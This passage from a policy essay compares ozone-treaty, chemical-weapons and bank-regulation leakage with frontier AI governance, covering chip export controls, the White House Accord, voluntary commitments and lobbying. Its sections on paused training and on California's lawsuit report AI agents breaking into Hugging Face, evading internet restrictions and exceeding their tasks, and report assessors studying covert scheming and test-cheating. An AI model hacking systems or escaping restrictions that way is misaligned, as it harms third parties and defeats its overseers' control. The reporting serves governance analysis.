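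Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, studies the question using ratification dates. In his model, each new member can make other governments either more likely to join or more inclined to wait, and he uses simulations to explore why. The trade bans and the fund began to matter in the same few years, so a model like this still has to rely on its assumptions to separate their effects.

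South Korea is probably the best evidence of the bans' effect. It exported cars and refrigerators to member countries and joined in 1992, although it did not draw on the fund. Taiwan could not join, because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it followed the limits to protect its exports. Both were export economies, so their cases do not show how the bans affected countries that sold little abroad.

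### Why American chemical companies wanted a weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, also restricts trade with non-members in ordinary industrial chemicals that can serve as ingredients for weapons. From 2000, members could no longer trade with non-members in the chemicals on its second list, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. For the more common chemicals on its third list, an exporter needs a certificate from the non-member's government stating how the buyer will use them.

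In early 1997 the United States had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but not ratified it, so American chemical companies were about to find themselves outside the agreement. Their trade association, which also ran Responsible Care, told the Senate that they could lose as much as $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

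The $600 million was the industry's own figure and only about 1 per cent of American chemical exports. The companies had other reasons to support the treaty. They did not make chemical weapons, they did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, and they had helped to negotiate inspection rules that protected their trade secrets. The trade limits seem to have added a commercial reason to a position that was already fairly easy to take.

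### How lending moved to foreign branches

A non-member can operate in the same country as members. A foreign bank can operate in Britain through a subsidiary, which is a separate British company, or through a branch, which is legally part of the parent bank. British regulators set the capital requirements of subsidiaries and British-owned banks, but a branch can lend to the same British borrowers under its home country's capital rules.

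Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek used this difference in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014). Between 1998 and 2007 the British regulator set a separate capital requirement for each bank and sometimes changed it, often because of concerns about the bank's management or systems. These changes are useful for research because they do not simply reflect demand for loans. The study first estimated how regulated banks responded when their requirements rose. It then matched each foreign branch with regulated banks that lent to similar industries, and estimated how the branch responded when those banks' requirements rose.

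The branches replaced about a third of the credit that regulated banks withdrew, so a £3 billion cut by regulated banks would reduce total lending by only about £2 billion. The true leakage may have been larger, because the estimate leaves out loans made directly from abroad and bonds that companies sold to investors. A third is still far from enough to cancel the rule's effect. A branch has to know its borrowers and fund its loans, so it cannot take over a competitor's business at once.

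Bank regulators later closed part of this gap by basing one requirement on the borrower's location. Under the third Basel accord, a country can require banks to hold more capital against loans to its residents during a credit boom. Other countries' supervisors then apply the same requirement to their own banks' loans there, up to an agreed limit. A lender therefore gains less from choosing a different legal form.

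### Smuggled CFCs

American CFC production ended in 1995, when millions of cars still had air conditioners that needed CFC-12. A federal tax on the chemical had reached $5.35 a pound that year, so a smuggler could avoid about $160 in tax on a standard 30-pound cylinder. Russian factories were still making CFCs after their deadline, and factories in China and India could make them legally until 2010.

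Smugglers often declared new CFCs as recycled ones, which were still legal to import and are chemically identical. Others declared that their cargo was only passing through an American port, then sold it in the United States. As with cigarettes, the tax they avoided made the risk worthwhile. Estimates of the trade in the mid-1990s ran as high as 20,000 tonnes a year, a serious problem for customs officers but less than 2 per cent of world use before the treaty.

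The United States prosecuted smugglers, and donor countries paid Russia to close its factories by the end of 2000. In 1997 the parties also agreed that every member would license imports and exports of the controlled substances, and the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes these licences as mandatory. They let officials compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports. A factory that reports no production and sells only in its own country does not appear in either set of records.

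### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

According to official reports, CFC production had ended worldwide by 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment continued to release CFC-11, but its concentration in the air should have fallen faster each year. Instead, by 2013 it was falling more slowly. Scientists reported in 2018 that new production was the likely cause.

Researchers could reach that conclusion without entering a factory. Two scientific networks measure CFC-11 at 13 remote sites around the world. Since researchers know roughly how quickly the gas breaks down, they can use these measurements to calculate how much new gas has entered the air. To locate the source, they use stations in South Korea and southern Japan, where polluted air from China sometimes arrives. When the concentration rises for a few hours, they use a weather model to trace the air to its origin. NOAA's *Factsheet for two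 papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives the results.

| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | 2008–2012 | 2014–2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 ± 10 | 70 ± 10 | 52 ± 10 |
| Eastern China | 7.2 ± 1.5 | 15 ± 4 | 5 ± 1 |

World emissions rose by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and eastern China accounted for roughly half of the increase. The researchers traced the Chinese part mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces.

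Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11 from insulation, so emissions alone do not prove that anyone was making it. The researchers therefore also checked carbon tetrachloride, from which factories make CFC-11, and CFC-12, which they usually produce at the same time. Emissions of both from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013, and they fell a year or two before emissions of CFC-11 did. This delay is consistent with production having stopped while recently made foam was still leaking CFC-11.

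In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces that admitted to using CFC-11 in insulating foam, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. The Chinese authorities then acted against illegal producers. By 2019 emissions from eastern China were lower than before the episode, and world emissions had fallen by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in one year. The publicity and the crackdown most likely explain these declines, although the earlier fall in the two related chemicals suggests that some producers had stopped before the announcement.

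The system that caught them had large gaps. About five years passed between the first slowdown and a public accusation. Eastern China accounts for 60 per cent (plus or minus 30 percentage points) of the later decline, and researchers could not locate the rest because much of the world has no station nearby. Air measurements also detect only gas that escapes, so they miss gas that factories seal into foam. NOAA estimates that the episode added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 stored in products, which will leak for decades. The effect on the ozone layer should still be small, because the additional chlorine amounts to less than 2.5 per cent of the chlorine that long-lived gases put into the atmosphere.

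Without the measurements, the illegal producers might have continued for much longer, since official production figures were zero. The measurements protect unusually well against false reports because they do not require permission from the company or its government.

### AI developers outside the American accord

The companies that signed the White House Accord are all American. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in China and Mistral in France did not sign it. The EU's AI Act still applies to Mistral, and Chinese developers must still pass a government security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. That assessment focuses largely on political content, so it may not catch the capabilities that worry American regulators.

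Many of these developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months that December. Both estimates are about a year old, and a single release can change the gap. They also rely largely on standard tests that developers can prepare models for, so the gap in practical work may be wider.

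The size of the gap would matter if the signatories agreed to slow down. Suppose outsiders are g months behind, and the signatories stop advancing for d months while outsiders continue at their usual speed. If the pause lasts longer than g months, the outsiders catch up and from then on build the most capable models. The pause therefore delays the frontier by d months or g months, whichever is smaller.

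| Outsiders' lag | Delay from a 6-month pause | Delay from a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 8 months | 6 months | 8 months |

On these figures, a year's pause would lose between a third and three-quarters of its intended effect. Outsiders would cause this loss by doing what they would have done anyway, so it is not leakage in the strict sense. Any outsiders who sped up to take the signatories' customers would increase the loss.

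The calculation is probably too pessimistic about a pause, because it assumes that outsiders do not depend on the leaders. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a competitor's model and trains its own model on the answers. This costs less than working out independently how to produce such answers, though the developer still needs a capable model to train. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why such copying is hard to notice.

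Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the other companies learned. But if copying matters as much as Anthropic claims, a pause by the leaders would also slow their imitators, who would have nothing newer to copy, and the delay would be longer than in the table. Distillation also lets a signatory help outsiders by selling access to its model, even if it keeps the parameters secret.

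A company that signed an AI agreement could also shift activity to forms the rule didn't cover. If the rule covered only public releases, a developer could keep its best model for its own research. If it applied above a certain size, a developer might combine several models below that size. Similarly, lending to the Leeds builder moved to a branch because the rule covered one legal form but not a close substitute.

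### Why a model file leaks differently

An outside producer has to make another tonne of CFCs to replace each tonne that members stop making, and a foreign bank branch has to fund each replacement loan itself. Because every additional tonne or loan costs money, leakage usually grows gradually. A regulator who closes a CFC factory also stops its supply.

A model costs a great deal to train but almost nothing to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If nine developers keep a dangerous model private and a tenth publishes an equivalent, anyone with suitable hardware can have it, and the tenth developer cannot take it back. The share of producers who comply is therefore a poor measure of how available the model is.

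Users can also retrain a published model to remove its safeguards. Each use of an outsider's model may then do more harm than a use of a signatory's, so less leakage is enough to cancel a rule's benefit. If each use of the outsider's model did twice as much harm on average, the rule would achieve nothing once such use replaced half of the use it prevented.

Copying a model file releases nothing into the air that a remote station could measure. Investigators can look for high electricity demand or chip purchases, but these show that someone is running a data centre, not which model it holds.

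A leaked model is less useful than this suggests, partly because it becomes outdated when better models appear, whereas CFC-12 made in 1996 cools a car as well as CFC-12 made in 1986. Running a model also takes processor time, so a person with one machine can have a very capable model but cannot run thousands of copies of it. Restrictions on chips can therefore limit how much people use a model, even when they cannot limit who has it.

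### Chips as the counterpart of the CFC trade ban

The most advanced AI chips are still difficult to make, and most developers want those designed by the American company Nvidia. This gives the United States some of the power over AI that the ozone treaty's members had over trade in CFCs, but it has used that power inconsistently.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the Commerce Department's presumption against licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The department now decides case by case. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. Sales of a product to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States, which lets China's computing capacity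 grow but ties that growth to American purchases.

In November the department addressed a gap that resembled the one in British bank regulation. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent one in Malaysia. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Under the new rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a certain amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule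 also covers intermediaries that train models for such companies. The rule depends on who the final customer is, much as the Basel requirement follows the borrower.

The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. It applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, so it appears to let a company rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. Splitting the chips this way would be inconvenient for training one large model, but much less so for running many copies of a finished one.

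The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. Customers with American headquarters are exempt if the sales are reported each month. The rule formally abolishes an export control on model weights that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 and nobody enforced. That control would not have covered published models.

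Smugglers have moved many chips despite these controls. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because so little of the trade can be observed directly. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips after relabeling them with the name of an invented company. CFC smugglers also used false labels, but they avoided $160 in tax on a heavy cylinder, whereas one advanced chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The middlemen in chip smuggling resemble those who bought centrifuge parts for Khan.

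Evidence about particular developers is weaker. According to Singh, a former OpenAI researcher claimed on social media in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models with Blackwell chips, which the United States bars companies from exporting to China. Even if he is right, the developers may not have smuggled any chips, because they could have rented them abroad before the new rule took effect.

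A country could escape Article 4's ban on CFC trade by joining the treaty or, like Colombia, by keeping to its limits. A Chinese developer that adopted every safety measure in the White House Accord would still face the same chip controls, because they depend on where the company has its headquarters. The controls can slow an outsider down, but they give it no reason to accept a safety agreement. They may even encourage China to develop its own chips, which would weaken any later offer of access in exchange for compliance.

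The controls are also part of a wider trade negotiation. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that a year later President Trump suggested Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones existed. An outsider that can bargain for chips directly has less reason to join a safety agreement to get them.

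Other measures would be closer to the ozone treaty. The Commerce Department said it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of the chip rules, The Vanguard USA reports. Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres there will have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their electricity use, which would give officials figures to compare with exporters' records. American policymakers have also discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models. A ban could keep the models out of banks and government offices, which have to show what software they use, but it would do much less to stop individuals from downloading them. Detecting their use would be even harder than the customs officer's problem with the circuit board, because a program or report written with a banned model need not contain any trace of it.

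### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither government has yet offered the other's developers access to chips or markets in return for safety measures. In September 2026 they took the more modest step of agreeing to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American one calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term, while the Chinese one uses the ordinary name, but the two are otherwise almost identical.

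Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, notes that no written statement included this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for cooperation on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a specific agreement on weapons.

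Shared testing methods could be useful, because a later agreement would need both governments to recognise a dangerous result. The incident channel might prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If a developer's agents broke into a foreign company's computers, the developer's government would first have to learn of it from the developer, and nothing in the agreement requires the developer to report it.

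The published terms contain no limit on training or releasing models, no inspections and no rule on open weights or distillation. They also leave out chips, which the two governments disagree about most. The November rule appeared three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese account of the talks, according to HeadTopics. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

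## What frontier AI developers have promised and what they have done

No international agreement limits frontier AI developers, so their only duties come from their own promises and a few laws. Most of the promises call for formal steps, such as setting up a committee or publishing a report. Far fewer require a company to give up sales, profit or speed. Developers have taken many of the formal steps. They also held back models and training in 2026, though usually after something had gone wrong rather than because a promise required it.

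### Promises and laws

| Commitment | Legal force | Typical formal step | Most costly duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | Join a safety forum | Secure models against theft |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | None | Publish a safety framework | Stop work on a model that is too dangerous |
| White House Accord, 2026 | None | Hire an auditor | Fix the problems found |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Supports the AI Act | Report to the Commission | Hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable |
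| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | Civil penalties | Publish a safety framework | Follow that framework |

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Some commitments were easy to meet. Within months, OpenAI (2023) announced that co-founding the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had fulfilled its promise to establish or join a safety forum.

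At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised more. Each would publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This is a demanding promise, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its model has reached it, much as banks estimate the risk of their own loans.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary too, but the AI Act's duties apply to companies whether or not they sign. Signing gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order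 a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit on fines applies to Meta and the signatories.

In the United States, most of the binding rules come from the states. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions state laws requiring safety plans and incident reports, an Illinois law requiring safety audits, and new California laws on validating AI auditors. California's 2025 law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

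The federal government has occasionally imposed restrictions that go beyond the companies' voluntary promises, without a new law. In June 2026 it used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market until the company had improved their security, according to Fortune (2026). That restriction was more costly than anything in the voluntary promises. As of August, the government had still not published the framework under which it reviews models.

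### The Accord's four layers

The White House Accord fits on one page, plus signatures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
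2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

Fixing problems could become a costly duty, but the Accord does not say how quickly a company must fix them, or whether it must keep a model off the market in the meantime. It sets no level of risk at which development must stop and no penalty for breaking a promise. Business Standard points out that the Accord also provides no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an auditor and agree its own terms. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino,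 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had made the 2023 commitments.

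The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. CNA (2026) gives the dates the White House announced.

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance |

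All of these are formal steps. A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the auditor does not start work until February. The White House gave no date for a first audit report and did not say that companies must publish it. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so six companies could adopt six different sets. Still, the dates are an improvement, because before the meeting nobody could say that a signatory was late.

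The president gave the task force 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due at almost the same time, around 1 February 2027. The task force may also let the industry establish a self-regulatory body, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

### How companies kept their 2023 commitments

The best evidence on whether AI companies keep voluntary promises comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and answered them for all 16 companies. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. They used only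 material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so a score of zero on a question means that a company gave no adequate evidence, though it may still have done what the question asked about.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Nvidia scored 50 per cent, and Apple, which had joined ten months later than anyone else, scored 13.

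Companies did worst at showing that they protect model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three, so the remaining two companies must have scored one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17 per cent, which matches the average Wang and colleagues give in their summary but not the 22.9 per cent in their results. Actual security may be better than these scores, because companies have reason to withhold details of their defences that would help thieves.

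The companies' highest average score, 92 per cent, was for the commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images. Half of the companies made no models that generate either, so they met the commitment automatically. The other half averaged 84 per cent.

The difference between formal steps and harder duties is especially clear in the scores for sharing information. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing safety information, because they all belonged to a consortium set up by a US government agency. Only 56 per cent showed that they shared information with other companies, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Similarly, every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them.

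These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. They cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because many companies would have tested their models and advertised the results anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent and the other ten companies 41 per cent, but the members include the largest developers, which have more staff to write safety reports. The data end before AI agents, which can act on their own for long periods, began breaking into other companies' systems.

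### When a promise became expensive

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Among the industry's promises that would be expensive to keep, this was one of the clearest. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies on formal steps, namely safety roadmaps and published risk reports.

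There is a reasonable argument for the change. If one careful company stops while its competitors continue, it loses customers and influence, and its competitors build the dangerous models anyway. DuPont had a similar worry about its European competitors. But a promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is when its competitors are close. Leading developers usually are close to one another, so the exception could cover most of the situations for which Anthropic made the promise.

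OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026. In July its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent got around internet restrictions during training, and OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It then shelved the next version of its Astra model because the new agent had gone beyond the scope of its tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic also suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks that summer.

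These decisions presumably cost money, since customers who want a better model can buy one from a competitor, and neither the 2023 commitments nor the Accord required them. They are therefore better evidence of restraint than any committee or report. But OpenAI had other reasons to act. The Hugging Face attack was public, regulators were investigating, and few businesses want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. Responsible Care reduced its members' accidents but not their pollution, and the pauses are likewise little evidence of how a developer would handle a danger that mostly threatened other people and was unknown outside the company. Outsiders also have to rely largely on OpenAI's account of what it stopped and for how long.

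OpenAI's board has some power to impose delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that has criticised the company's structure, quotes court testimony that the board's safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no resistance. The group adds that nobody has explained when or why the committee made these requests. A formal committee of this kind can produce a costly decision, which makes the Accord's fourth layer more promising than its text suggests. That layer still depends on the committee receiving accurate information.

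Outside testers have had much less influence on timing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long they had with several models. The research group METR had about two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and biosecurity testers had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before the model's release. Longer testing would delay sales, and the Accord sets no minimum testing time.

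Disclosure is easier for a company, but the company can still control it. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a procedure for reporting cases in which its models behave in unintended ways, and disclosed six incidents it had not reported before, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express. One of them had happened eleven months earlier, in October 2025. Under the procedure, OpenAI's senior staff decide which cases need further investigation.

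### OpenAI's four outside assessors

On 12 September 2026, soon after Anthropic promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and said that the work also supported its commitments under the Accord.

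| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Data and model versions from that run | Findings after redaction |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and cheating | A handful of models for six weeks from early December | A report covering released models only |
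| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", not further defined | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's arrangements with METR and Apollo give them more than outside testers usually get. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run, and OpenAI cannot remove something from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

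OpenAI has also given the assessors less access than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to its staff. Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI fired him, accused the company of quietly retreating from an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

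Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and chooses which employees they may meet. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the objection is fair. Still, some vetting makes sense for people who will handle valuable secrets, and Transluce reduces one conflict of interest by taking no payment from OpenAI.

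The limits on publication seem more serious than the vetting. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and Transluce could not publish its results on an unreleased model. The board's safety committee, which has power over releases, will receive Transluce's full report, but customers and most regulators may not see the findings. None of the four assessors can stop a release, whereas a tanker without an approved survey could not trade. Apollo's four months will also end well after the Accord's first two deadlines, so OpenAI can have its auditors in place on time before it has any final conclusions from Apollo.

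### Who could enforce a voluntary promise

The Accord has no penalties, but a company that lies about keeping it may break consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, including claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. The FTC would have a fairly simple case if a developer advertised that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, but proving that the controls were not "robust" would be much harder.

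The FTC's usual method is slow, because it generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. It first obtains an order, and can then fine the company if it violates that order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force that oversees the Accord, according to Crowell & Moring. His dual role could make the agency better informed about the signatories, but also reluctant to admit that one of them has broken the Accord.

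State attorneys general have been more active. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to change from a non-profit to a for-profit structure, and California and Delaware could have complicated or blocked the plan. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reports that the two states' attorneys general used the opportunity to demand more information about OpenAI's safety precautions. The eventual agreements included oversight of the business by the non-profit, but this kind of pressure works only while a company needs something from the state.

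California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the same day the company announced its assessors. Attorney General Rob Bonta claims that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, but that, according to Bonta, it ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and points to the safeguards and reports it has produced since the attack.

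The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on what the court counts as a violation. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI had told Bonta's office about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during tests. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. But it might count misleading statements, or the people who received them. California courts did something similar with Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic implants, and the penalty came to $302 million in 2022.

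Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could impose the kind of costly duty that the voluntary promises mostly lack, and OpenAI could be penalized for disobeying it. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

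Deception law can encourage companies to promise less, because it punishes them for saying one thing and doing another. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its promise to pause, so it would be hard to accuse it of deceiving anyone about its policy since then. The nuisance claim against OpenAI does not have this weakness, since it concerns the danger from the company's testing and would apply even if the company had promised nothing.

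## Money and lobbying around rules for frontier AI

How much revenue a company has at stake doesn't by itself predict its position on regulating frontier AI. A limit on frontier models would threaten nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue but only a small part of Meta's. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have been more willing to accept regulation, and Meta spends more on federal lobbying than the two combined.

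### What each company could lose

The table gives rough stake ratios for a rule limiting the training or release of frontier models. The percentages in the middle column come from the companies' annual reports for 2024 (Nvidia's fiscal year ended in January 2025).

| Company | Where its revenue comes from | Stake ratio |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Almost entirely AI models | Nearly 100% |
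| Google | Mostly advertising; cloud computing, only partly AI, was 12% | Perhaps 10% |
| Meta | Advertising, 98% | Under 5% |
| SpaceX, the parent of xAI | Also rocket launches and satellite internet | Partial |
| Nvidia | Data-centre products, 88% | Low directly, high indirectly |

Google and Meta also use AI to answer searches and sell advertisements, so these ratios understate what a long freeze would cost them. Nvidia earns little from its own models, but developers buy its chips to train and run theirs. The company is worth about $6 trillion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). If a limit on training took 1 per cent off that value, shareholders would lose $60 billion, about 10,000 times what Nvidia spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

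The cost of a rule also depends on what it requires. Suppose a new model would bring its developer an extra $150 million a month (an invented figure) after computing costs.

| Duty | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Outside audit by 20 people for six months | $5 million |
| 14-day delay before release | $70 million |
| 30-day delay | $150 million |
| 90-day delay | $450 million |
| A year without a new model | $1.8 billion |

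A delay costs a developer less if its competitors have to wait too, because customers then have no better alternative. A ban on training would leave current models on sale, but the developer would still have to pay for chips and data centres it had already ordered. Audits cost so much less than delays that a company can easily accept audits while opposing delays. This may explain why Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who reportedly opposed a review period in May 2026, signed the White House Accord with its outside audits in September. Mascellino reports that, according to the Accord, turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

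### Lobbying and campaign money

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record.

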